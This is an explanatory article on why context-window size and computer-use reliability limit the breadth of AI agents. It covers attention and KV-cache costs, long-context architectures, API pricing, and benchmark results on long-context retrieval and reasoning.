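# Context windows and computer use as limits on the breadth of AI agents

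## What context windows and computer-use agents are, and why both are called bottlenecks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening a file, running a program, sending a message, or clicking a button. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works toward a goal over many actions. Developers and commentators often name two limits that keep agents from doing most of the work people do at computers. One is how much information an agent can hold and use at once, which depends on the model's context window. The other is how reliably it can operate ordinary programs through the screen, a skill developers call computer use.

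Filing an expense claim involves both context windows and computer use. Suppose an employee wants to be reimbursed for a conference trip. The hotel invoice and train tickets are in email, along with a message from the finance department about the rules, including a daily cap on meals. The card charges are on the bank's site. The claim goes into a web form on the employer's system, one line per item, with a date picker, a drop-down menu of cost codes and a button for uploading receipts. The task is easy enough that a newly hired assistant could do it in half an hour.

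### Tokens and the context window

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Images also take up tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. *Context windows*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the window as a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. A model may have learned a lot about expense policies in general from its training, but a particular employer's meal cap has to be in the window for the model to use it.

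Instructions, documents, earlier exchanges and the reply in progress all share the context window. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which the newsletter AlphaSignal, in *What Claude’s 1M Token Context Window Unlocks for Developers*, compares to ten novels or one huge codebase. The window is a hard limit, and on recent Claude models a reply that reaches it stops. Accuracy and recall also decline as the window fills, which Anthropic calls "context rot". A model's effective context, the length up to which it still does a given task about as well as on short inputs, can therefore be much smaller than the advertised window.

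### The agent loop

On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. The harness, the software around the model, turns the model into an agent by running a loop. For the expense claim, the harness sends the model the employee's request and a picture of the screen, which shows the inbox. The model produces reasoning and then an action in a fixed format, such as a click at a given position followed by typing "hotel invoice". The harness carries out the action, takes a new picture, adds everything to the record and sends the record back to the model. Each round of observing, deciding and acting is called a step.

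In the simplest harness, the model retains only what the harness sends it again at each step. Anthropic describes the same pattern for conversations, where each turn's input contains the whole history so far, including the model's earlier outputs, and context window use grows linearly with the number of turns.

Suppose each step of screen work adds a plausible 2,000 tokens for the screenshot, the reasoning and the action. An expense claim that takes 60 steps would then produce a record of 120,000 tokens. A window of 32,000 tokens, the size that came with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, would be full after 16 steps, while a window of a million tokens would last for 500. Real harnesses trim the record, but operating a screen still helps fill the window, so the two limits are connected.

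They still produce different failures. An agent has a context problem if it claims a dinner at full price because the finance department's message is forty steps back and no longer affects the output. If it works out the right date but clicks the neighboring day in the date picker, the failure is in computer use.

An agent can use many programs without the screen, through an API, which is an interface meant for other software. With a connector to the email service, for example, it can fetch the hotel invoice in a single request. But somebody has to write each connector, and the program's owner has to allow it. The bank may not offer API access to a customer's agent, and the employer's claim form may be an in-house page that no outside developer has seen. A computer-use agent is a model with a harness that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, sometimes with code as well.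 It relies on the graphical interface, meaning the windows, buttons and menus already there for people to use.

The main reason to think computer use matters for the range of work an agent can do is that one general skill could replace a very large number of separate connectors to software tools, provided the skill is dependable. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters in September 2026 that the field had been "bottlenecked" by people painstakingly writing connectors to tools that humans can already use. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports the remark, along with Brockman's recollection that OpenAI's researchers discussed training an agent on pixels, keyboards and mice in the company's earliest days. Brockman was launching a product at the time and had an incentive to praise the approach, but the reasoning is sound enough without the product.

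### Breadth and peak ability

Breadth here means the range of different kinds of work an agent can do acceptably, and peak ability means how good it is in its best field. An agent can have high peak ability but little breadth. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form a computer can check. Very few people could do either, but neither result is much evidence of whether the models can handle expense claims or the several hundred other tasks that office workers do.

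Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to mix breadth with level. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses the term for an AI that matches most human experts (the level) at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer" (the breadth). This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even so, Mollick judges Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" there because its competence is jagged, meaning that it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

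The two limits may hurt breadth more than peak ability. A mathematical problem usually comes with most of the information needed to work on it, while office work often depends on facts scattered across old messages and on programs that can only be used through a screen. But thirty hours of work on a proof presumably strains a context window too.

### The claim as Aschenbrenner put it in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of the bottleneck claim in June 2024, in a series of essays titled *Situational Awareness*. The opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, projects AI progress to 2027 from growth in computing power, better algorithms and what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", which means fixing obvious handicaps that keep a model from applying abilities it already has. Models at the time had no long-term memory, could not use a computer, mostly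 answered without reasoning first, and could not work independently for a week to complete a project. Aschenbrenner named three ingredients that would turn such a chatbot into something like a coworker.

The first was a solution to the "onboarding problem". Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents, chat history or code. The hire becomes useful after a month, and a very long context might make a model useful in the same way. Windows had already grown from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini had also learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, from a dictionary and grammar materials placed in its window. That is a striking result, but a company's chat history may be harder to learn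 from because, unlike a grammar, it isn't written to teach.

Models also needed more time to think. Aschenbrenner estimated that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens of coherent reasoning GPT-4 could manage equaled a few minutes of human work, while millions of tokens would equal months. A modest amount of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, might be enough to teach it to plan and correct its own errors.

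The remaining ingredient, "perhaps the most straightforward of the three," was full use of a computer, including joining video calls, writing email, reading shared documents, and using the same applications as everyone else. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o, then new, could search the web but could not use Microsoft Excel. With all three ingredients in place, Aschenbrenner expected a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could onboard like a new employee and leave to work alone on a project for weeks. It would need a better underlying model than GPT-4, but possibly not a much better one.

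The essay is more careful than the slogans people took from it. Aschenbrenner allowed that unhobbling might stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He also conceded that long context had so far helped models take in tokens much more than produce them, since a model left to work for a while would go off course or get stuck. The three ingredients already depended on one another in his account, which linked computer use on long tasks to progress on thinking time.

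An early objection drew on experience with existing context windows, which had grown faster than many people expected but had helped less than expected. Programmers using a coding assistant no longer had to keep the relevant code close to the cursor, which was convenient but hardly made the assistant a new kind of worker. On this view, models lacked the ability to keep track of their own work while doing it, and without that, neither a bigger window nor access to a computer would help much. The objection also held that proposing that models produce far more tokens and stay on course only restated the problem. Part of the objection looked wrong after December 2024, when OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and it became clear that more thinking time could improve reasoning. The point about windows is harder to dismiss, because a larger window gives a model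 more material without making it better at using it.

By late 2026, context windows of about a million tokens are standard among the leading models. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with a maximum input of 922,000. The software directory TrustList lists the same total for its successor, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and a million for *Claude Fable 5.2*. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed a million in 2024, so the largest windows have grown less since then than the typical one. Computer use has become a main selling point. The launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling out online forms, updating customer records and organizing calendars, tasks close to the expense claim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, points out that Anthropic had a test version of computer use in 2024, and that most people still don't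 use it as a normal part of working on a computer.

### Three claims inside the word "bottleneck"

When people call context or computer use a bottleneck, they may mean any of these:

- The limit exists.
- The limit explains why agents are competent at some kinds of work and not at others.
- Agents cannot become competent across many kinds of work until the limit is gone.

People often slide from one to another, and the evidence for each is different.

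Both limits can be measured. Context windows have a published size, and tests show how often computer-use agents fail at what they attempt. Both figures change within months. A limit can also be real but matter little. For example, people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, but they run large organizations with the help of written records.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner made the causal claim that GPT-4 was uneven mostly because it was hobbled, and that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there". The natural test is to keep the model fixed, lift the limit and see whether the agent gets better at many kinds of work. Aschenbrenner cites a similar comparison from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On METR's tasks for agents, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the version OpenAI released 20%, and later versions with further training, better tools and a better harness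 nearly 40%. The underlying model was the same throughout, so much of the early failure came from lacking things that developers could add later. But the comparison combines several changes, so it does not isolate the effect of a longer context window, and Aschenbrenner does not list operating a screen among those changes. The early objection about windows offers a rival explanation, that agents fail because they lose track of what they are doing and would do so with a window of any size.

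Necessity is a stronger claim and does not follow from the other two, because a limit may cause today's failures and still have a way around it. An agent with a small window could write each amount into a file as soon as it finds the receipt, then let the email drop out of the record. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can similarly keep notes and search earlier context windows. If the bank lets customers download a statement, the agent can read the charges with a few lines of code instead of clicking through the site. Whether such workarounds count as removing the limit depends partly on what "removing" means, and counting every workaround as removal makes the necessity claim true by definition.

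Aschenbrenner mostly argued that longer context, more thinking time and full computer access, added to a slightly better model, would be roughly sufficient for a remote worker. He made little effort to show that they are necessary, which is a separate claim and could be wrong even if the first is right. If an agent with a very large context window and flawless computer use still did poor work in most occupations, that would count against sufficiency. The claim of necessity would be refuted by an agent that did acceptable work across many occupations despite a small window and unreliable computer use.

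## Why long contexts are costly to run and hard to train

Almost all large language models use an operation called attention to relate the tokens in their input to one another. Attention accounts for most of the extra cost of running a model on a long context, and part of the difficulty of training a model to handle one.

### How attention works

A model first turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. In an attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to that point, including the token itself. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), which is large when the vectors point in similar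 directions. The model converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, then averages the values using those weights. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) defines full attention this way, as a sum of values weighted by the similarity of queries and keys. In symbols, for token t:

```
weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ exp(q_t · k_r / √d)    (sum over r ≤ t)
output(t)    = Σ weight(t, s) × v_s                           (sum over s ≤ t)
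```

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the number of entries in each query and key.

Suppose the model is about to write the amount for a dinner in the expense claim. If training has gone well, the query at that point matches the keys of the words about the meal cap in the finance department's message. The values from that message then get a large share of the weight, so the cap affects the amount even though the message is forty steps back. Each layer does this in parallel with many sets of matrices, called heads, and different heads can match on different things.

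Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so an input of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2 comparisons, which is on the order of n squared. An input of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons and an input of a million takes about 500 billion, in every head of every layer. For short inputs, these comparisons are a small part of the total arithmetic, because the rest of the model does a larger, fixed amount for each token however long the input is. In a typical model with 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), attention needs roughly as much arithmetic as everything else once a token has about 50,000 others before it.

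### The KV cache

Each token draws only on the tokens before it, so later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones. The server can compute these keys and values once and store them in the KV cache. Producing a new token then takes one new query, key and value per head instead of reprocessing the whole input. But the new query must still be compared with every stored key, so the chips read the entire cache again for each token of the reply.

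The size of the cache is easy to work out. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the count of stored numbers as 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Multiplying by the bytes each number takes up gives the memory. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, which are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024:

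```
2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token
```

The cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 328 GB for a million tokens. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 GB of memory, so one user's full window would fill more than four of them, not counting the model. To write a 1,000-token reply, the chips would have to read about 328 TB of cache.

Many users can share one copy of the model, but each needs a separate cache for their own text. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) finds that at long context, the full-attention layers account for most of the time spent on each new token. They also determine how many requests a deployment can serve at once. A user with a very long context is expensive to serve partly because the same chips could have served many users with short ones.

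### Storing less for each token

Llama 3 70B already saves memory through grouped-query attention. Each layer has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values. Without this sharing, the keys and values for a million tokens would need 2.6 terabytes. Sharing reduces variety somewhat, since all the heads in a group have to use the same keys.

Multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache further by storing one compressed vector per token and reconstructing the keys and values from it. In the open model Ring-2.5-1T, this makes the cache about 4.5 times smaller than grouped queries do, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). Developers can also store each number in fewer bits, which reduces precision. All these methods shrink the cache by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the input.

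### Reading only part of the record

Most of the attention weights in a long context are close to zero, so a model can often skip most of the comparisons between tokens. Sparse attention restricts each new token to a small set of earlier ones, often fewer than 10% of the context (*Lil*, 2026). The hard part is choosing that set without first comparing the new token with every earlier one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published its solution in detail. Its V3.2 model uses a "lightning indexer", a small scoring system that uses little compute and runs before the main attention. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the two stages. The indexer compares much shorter queries and keys, typically in four heads, and gives every earlier token a score. The main attention then runs only on the k tokens with the highest scores, so its work grows with n × k instead of n squared. The indexer still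 scores every pair, so its own work grows with n squared, but with a much smaller constant. V3.2 must also store all its keys and values, because the main attention might use any of them for the next token.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek continued training the model after adding the indexer, so that it could adapt to seeing only a selection of the context. DeepSeek kept sparse attention on through the later training stages, including reinforcement learning. The company reports a significant speedup on long inputs.

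DeepSeek later shrank the cache itself in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *LeanSparse* (2026) describes how V4-Flash, the smaller version, alternates two kinds of layer. One kind compresses the history and uses an indexer to select from it, while the other compresses the history much more heavily. Both also keep a sliding window for direct access to the most recent tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the first kind shortens the stored history about fourfold by pooling entries with learned weights. The vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running models, reports that compression across the design ranges from 4 to 128 times, and that using a single vector as both key and value saves a further factor of two.

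NVIDIA reports that V4 needs 73% less arithmetic per token and 90% less cache than V3.2. Hugging Face estimates that V4 needs roughly 2% of the cache used by a grouped-query design with 8 key-value heads, like the one in the 328 GB example. If that ratio held for the example, a million tokens would take under 7 GB and fit easily on a single chip.

V4 loses some exactness about the distant past. An invoice number from forty steps ago may sit in an entry that blends its digits with the surrounding text, or the indexer may rank it too low to be read at all. Text within the sliding window avoids both problems. Since sparse reading uses only a few entries per token, the server can also move most of the cache to the host computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful. *LeanSparse* does this and leaves only the indexer's keys on the chip.

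### Replacing the cache with a running summary

Linear attention gets rid of the growing cache altogether. Each layer keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, called its state, and updates it once per token. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) writes the update as

```
S_t = A_t(S_{t−1}) + B_t
```

where A_t transforms the old state, usually fading some of it, and B_t adds the contribution of the new token. The cost per token stays the same whether the token is the hundredth or the millionth. State-space layers such as Mamba have the same property.

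But a fixed table has limited capacity. In the linear layers that *What Broke & Why* (2026) discusses, the state is about 128 by 128 numbers per head and can keep about 128 associations distinct. The state does not store tokens separately, so the model cannot look up an individual earlier token as it could with a cache. *KVBuffer* (2026) reports that plain linear attention is worse than standard attention at finding information in long contexts and gives lower quality overall.

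Most developers of such models therefore mix the two. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear use three linear layers for every full-attention layer. Other models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, alternate full attention with sliding-window layers, and *HySparse* (2026) notes that the window can be as short as 128 tokens. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how much cache data two models generated per second on inputs of 32,000 tokens. MiMo-V2-Flash produced 4.66 gigabits, while MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention throughout, produced 59.93, about 13 times as much. The models also differ in other ways, so attention may not explain the whole gap. In Ring-2.5-1T, using seven linear layers for every full-attention layer shrank the cache by a factor of about 8, and combining this with the compressed vectors cut it to about a thirty-sixth.

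A hybrid model's cache still grows with the input, but it is smaller. With full attention in 20 of its 80 layers, the Llama-sized model would need 82 GB for a million tokens instead of 328 GB. In the Qwen3.5 models, the cache of the remaining full-attention layers is larger than all the fixed states combined once the input passes 768 tokens. Researchers are now trying to reduce the resources those layers need as well. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that DeepSeek-V4.1 reuses one layer's cache and selected tokens in other layers.

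Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the attention designs of their flagship models. They presumably use some of these methods, but outsiders can only guess which ones and what the models lose as a result.

### Word order and the length of training texts

Even with enough memory for a million tokens, a model can produce nonsense past the length it was trained on because of how it represents word order. The attention formula does not depend on token position, so shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the weighted average unchanged. Most current models add order with rotary position embedding (RoPE).

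RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the difference between their angles, so position affects the result only through the distance between the tokens. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. With a head size of 128 and the original settings, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The fast pairs distinguish neighboring tokens, while the slow ones distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones.

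In a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns through only 27 degrees over the full length of a text. At a distance of 100,000 tokens, it makes almost two full turns, passing through angles that never occurred in training. The attention weights can then be badly wrong, even on text that would be easy in a short input.

The simplest fix is to compress the positions. If the model treats token 32,768 as if it were at position 4,096, and scales the positions in between to match, all the angles stay within the familiar range. But neighboring tokens then differ by an eighth of the usual angle, which makes them harder to tell apart. Later methods leave the fast pairs mostly alone and slow down the others. Meta did something similar for Llama 3 by changing one constant in RoPE from 10,000 to 500,000, which stretches the slowest turn to about 2.6 million tokens. The model then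 needs some further training on long texts to adjust to the new angles. LongRoPE, one of these later methods, extended windows past two million tokens with fairly little extra training. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), a more recent attempt at million-token inputs, cites LongRoPE among other techniques.

Training on long texts is expensive because the computation for attention grows quadratically with length, as it does when running the model. Developers therefore do most of the training on short texts and extend the window in a final phase that uses long ones. Suitable material for that phase is scarce. Few documents run to a million tokens, and even in those that do, a reader can usually guess the next word from the last page or two. A model trained to predict the next word therefore gains little from using anything further back. Joining short documents together fills the window but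 doesn't teach the model about distant connections, because the combined text contains none.

Large software projects are better training material, since a function in one file may depend on a definition in another. Developers can also construct examples, as in NExtLong, which cuts a document into pieces and puts similar but irrelevant text between them so that the model has to connect the pieces across a distance. Records of agents at work may be the most relevant source for training agents, because a detail from step 3 can determine whether step 200 is right. But producing these records means running agents for hundreds of steps, which again requires the heavy computation of long contexts. A model can therefore have a long context window without having had much training in using it.

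### Windows and prices in late 2026

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of a million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for all four of its latest models, including the cheapest. OpenAI's flagships have the same output limit. Their context window is slightly larger and equals the maximum input plus the maximum output. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also accepts a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*.

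Prices are in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Window | Input | Cached input | Output | Surcharge on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | Above 272,000 tokens, double for input and cached input, 1.5 times for output |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,000,000 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | None |

Cached input is text the server has already processed and whose keys and values it has kept. The GPT-6.2 figures are from TrustList, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the same basic rates. OpenAI applies the same surcharge to the earlier GPT-6 Astra, whose base prices are a little higher. Argon's prices doubled on December 1, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), and the cached price in the table assumes Google kept its 95% discount.

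OpenAI's surcharge applies to the whole request, not just the part above the threshold. A prompt of 272,000 uncached tokens costs $2.18 on GPT-6.2 Astra, and one that is a thousand tokens longer costs $4.37. Anthropic and Google also used to charge more for requests above 200,000 tokens, with Google doubling the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's *Pricing* now lists the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. This could mean that attention has become much cheaper to run, or that customers with short requests are subsidizing those with long ones.

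### What a long agent task costs

For an agent, the price of a single long request matters less than the price of sending a growing record again and again. Here is an illustrative case. Suppose a task takes 318 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, so that the finished record has 636,000 tokens and fits in any of the windows in the table. At step 1 the model processes 2,000 tokens, at step 2 it processes 4,000, and so on up to 636,000. The total is

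```
2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 318) = 2,000 × 50,721 ≈ 101 million tokens
```

or about 160 times the length of the record. This growth comes on top of the quadratic cost of attention and would remain even if attention were free of it. The 60-step expense claim, at the same 2,000 tokens per step, comes to only 3.7 million tokens. The longer task has about five times as many steps and needs 28 times as much input.

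At Fable 5.2's full input price, the 101 million tokens would cost $812. Caching reduces this to about $27, because only 2,000 tokens are new at each step and the server can reuse its work on the rest. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists a price of $10 per million tokens for writing to a cache that lasts five minutes. Writing the 636,000 tokens once costs $6.36, and rereading 100.8 million tokens from the cache costs $20.16. If 300 of the 2,000 tokens in each step are the model's own output, the total rises by another $4.

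On GPT-6.2 Astra, every request after step 136 costs double because the record has passed 272,000 tokens. The total input bill is about $1,474 without caching and $83 with it. On Gemini 4 Argon, the input would cost $406 without caching and about $23 with it, before any fee for storing the cache.

So a long record is affordable as long as it stays cached, but agents can easily lose the cache. The stored keys and values at each position depend on everything before it, so if the harness deletes an old screenshot, the server has to reprocess all the text after the screenshot. Caches also expire. If the agent stops after the 318 steps and waits an hour for a manager's approval, the five-minute cache will be gone, and resuming will cost another $6.36 before the agent does anything new.

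## How much of a long context models can use

A record that fits in the window and stays cached helps only if the model uses the right parts of it. How well it does this depends on the task, so a model has no single effective context length. The same model may find a sentence anywhere in a million tokens but miscount the receipts in 100,000 tokens. Researchers have built increasingly difficult tests to find where accuracy starts to fall.

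### Finding one planted sentence

In the easiest test, a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. For the expense claim, the equivalent would be finding the daily cap on meals when exactly one message in a year of email gives it. Greg Kamradt, a software developer, popularized the test in November 2023 by hiding a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco among Paul Graham's essays. He varied the length of the text and the position of the sentence. GPT-4 Turbo, which had a 128,000-token window, began to miss the sentence when the text reached around 73,000 tokens. A few months later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found such sentences more than 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens.

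In a slightly harder test from the same year, Liu, Lin, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 20 short passages from Wikipedia, one of which contained the answer. The whole input was only about 4,000 tokens, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy still depended on where that passage appeared. The model got 75.8% of the questions right when the passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it came tenth. It got 56.1% right with no passages at all, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage.

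*RULER*, by Hsieh, Sun, Kriman and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA, replaced the search for a single sentence with 13 tasks, such as finding several items, tracing a chain of variables and listing the most common words. It counted a length as usable if the model's average score stayed above 85.6%, the score of Meta's small Llama 2 7B on inputs of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 met that standard up to 64,000 tokens, half its window. Only about half of the models advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens met it at that length.

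These results shaped the common view that long windows are mostly for show. For plain retrieval, that view is now out of date.

### Finding one of several near-identical items

The multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) test makes retrieval harder by adding passages that resemble the target. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes the input as a long synthetic conversation in which the same request comes up repeatedly. Suppose a user asks for a poem about tapirs eight times, with requests for other poems and other texts about tapirs in between, then asks for the sixth tapir poem again, word for word. Eight poems match "poem about tapirs", so the model has to keep track of their order. An agent has the same problem when its record holds six drafts of a claim and the manager approved only one.

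OpenAI's grader measures how similar the text of each reply is to the right answer and averages the results, so a score of 96% is close to, but not exactly, the share of correct answers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the version with eight lookalikes at a million tokens. On inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the shortfall from a perfect score shrank by a factor of about seven. On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, the two models scored 100% and 91.5%. OpenAI lists the best score at any level of reasoning effort, so lower-effort settings may do worse.

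Scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies group input lengths differently. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, for example, reports a cumulative score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and a separate score for inputs of one million tokens only. The cumulative score includes many shorter inputs, which are easier.

Developers also publish fewer comparable scores than they used to. OpenAI's table leaves the MRCR columns for Claude and Gemini models blank. Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 covers 14 tests, from coding to robotics, but none measures retrieval from a long text. Developers may be omitting these scores because results this close to the maximum no longer help sell a model. GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon have similar context windows, but this isn't evidence that they match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy.

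### Finding facts that share no words with the question

In both of these tests, the question repeats words from the relevant passage, which attention can easily match. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. In one example, a planted sentence states that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question shares no words with the sentence.

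All but two of the models tested in *NoLiMa* fell below half of their short-input scores by 32,000 tokens, although all had advertised windows of at least 128,000. GPT-4o did better than most, but still dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. *NoLiMa* defines effective context as the length at which a model keeps 85% of its short-input score. GPT-4o's effective context was 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its window. Reasoning before answering helps, presumably because the model can write down related terms, such as the names of buildings in Dresden, and then look for literal matches. But o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored only about 31% on the hardest items at 32,000 tokens.

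These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably a good deal better. The gains on MRCR don't prove this, though, because MRCR prompts repeat the wording of the original request, which gives the model something to search for. In office work, an agent often has no such cue. If the finance department's message excludes alcohol and a restaurant bill lists two glasses of Riesling, the agent has to connect them unprompted.

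### Following links

GraphWalks, a test OpenAI released in 2025, fills the window with a list of one-way links between nodes that have random names. Take a list with only four links:

```
A → B    A → C    B → D    C → E
```

One type of question asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link to it. For example, D's only parent is B. The other type asks for a breadth-first search (BFS), which here means finding all nodes exactly a given number of links from a starting node. For example, D and E are two links from A. Real versions have thousands of links, and because the node names are random, the model cannot guess the links from general knowledge.

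In June 2026, Anthropic published F1 scores for four models at two lengths. F1 penalizes both missing nodes and wrong ones. If the right answer is D and E and the model gives D and F, its F1 is 50%.

| Model | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
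| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Finding a node's parents takes one pass through the list to look for an exact string, and Mythos 5 scores almost as well at full length. A breadth-first search has to look up every node it has just found, then the nodes those lead to, so missing one early means missing everything reached through it. On this task, Mythos 5's score drops 12 points between the two lengths and GPT-5.5's drops 28. The closest everyday equivalent is an email that refers to a contract whose annex sets the rate, though real documents usually contain more clues than random names do.

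Customers cannot check the longest results, because the problems in the million-token set exceed the limit of Anthropic's public API.

### Combining evidence from the whole input

The answers so far have depended on a few places in the text, but some questions depend on nearly all of it. For example, to answer "How much did the sales team spend on meals last year?", the model must read every receipt, decide whether it is for a meal, and add up the amounts.

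*Oolong* (Bertsch et al., 2025) tests this. In one half, the model gets a long list of short texts with dates and user names and has to answer questions such as which category of text is most common, or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. The texts are not labeled by category, so the model has to classify each one itself. The other half uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many dice rolls there were in an episode. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on both halves at 128,000 tokens. Any of these models can easily classify one of the short texts, so the main difficulty is presumably classifying a great many of them and keeping count.

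*LongBench v2*, by Bai, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tests models on material closer to what professionals read. Its 503 multiple-choice questions cover reports, novels, code and other texts from 8,000 to 2 million words long. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, the best model answering directly got 50.1%, and o1-preview, which reasoned first, got 57.7%. Guessing would give 25%. We can learn little from the comparison with people, because 15 minutes is not enough to read a long report. The benefit from reasoning is informative, because a model that works through the text in writing can store intermediate results.

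AA-LCR is a shorter test with harder questions. Artificial Analysis describes it as 100 questions on sets of real documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, written so that no single passage contains the answer. A typical question requires comparing financial figures across several companies' reports. When the test launched in August 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported scores from 14.0% for LG's Exaone 4.0 32B to 69.3% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, beat the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, so reasoning did not make up for handling long input poorly.

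Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* reports scores on a revised version of the test. By November 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had the top score at 88.7%, while Step 5 Preview scored 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 86.3%. With 100 questions, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 3 points, so these differences are too small to rank the three models reliably. Artificial Analysis still counted the test toward its overall index in September, but its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a newer version of the index without it. Models now seem mostly able to combine evidence from 100,000 tokens of ordinary business documents, at least when they are told what to compare.

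Models do much worse on medical records. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* uses a test by the company Wisedocs in which a model answers questions about long, fragmented patient files like those insurance reviewers read. A response passes only if graders judge it complete and find no claim that contradicts the record. On the harder questions, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best pass rate in November 2026, at 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%.

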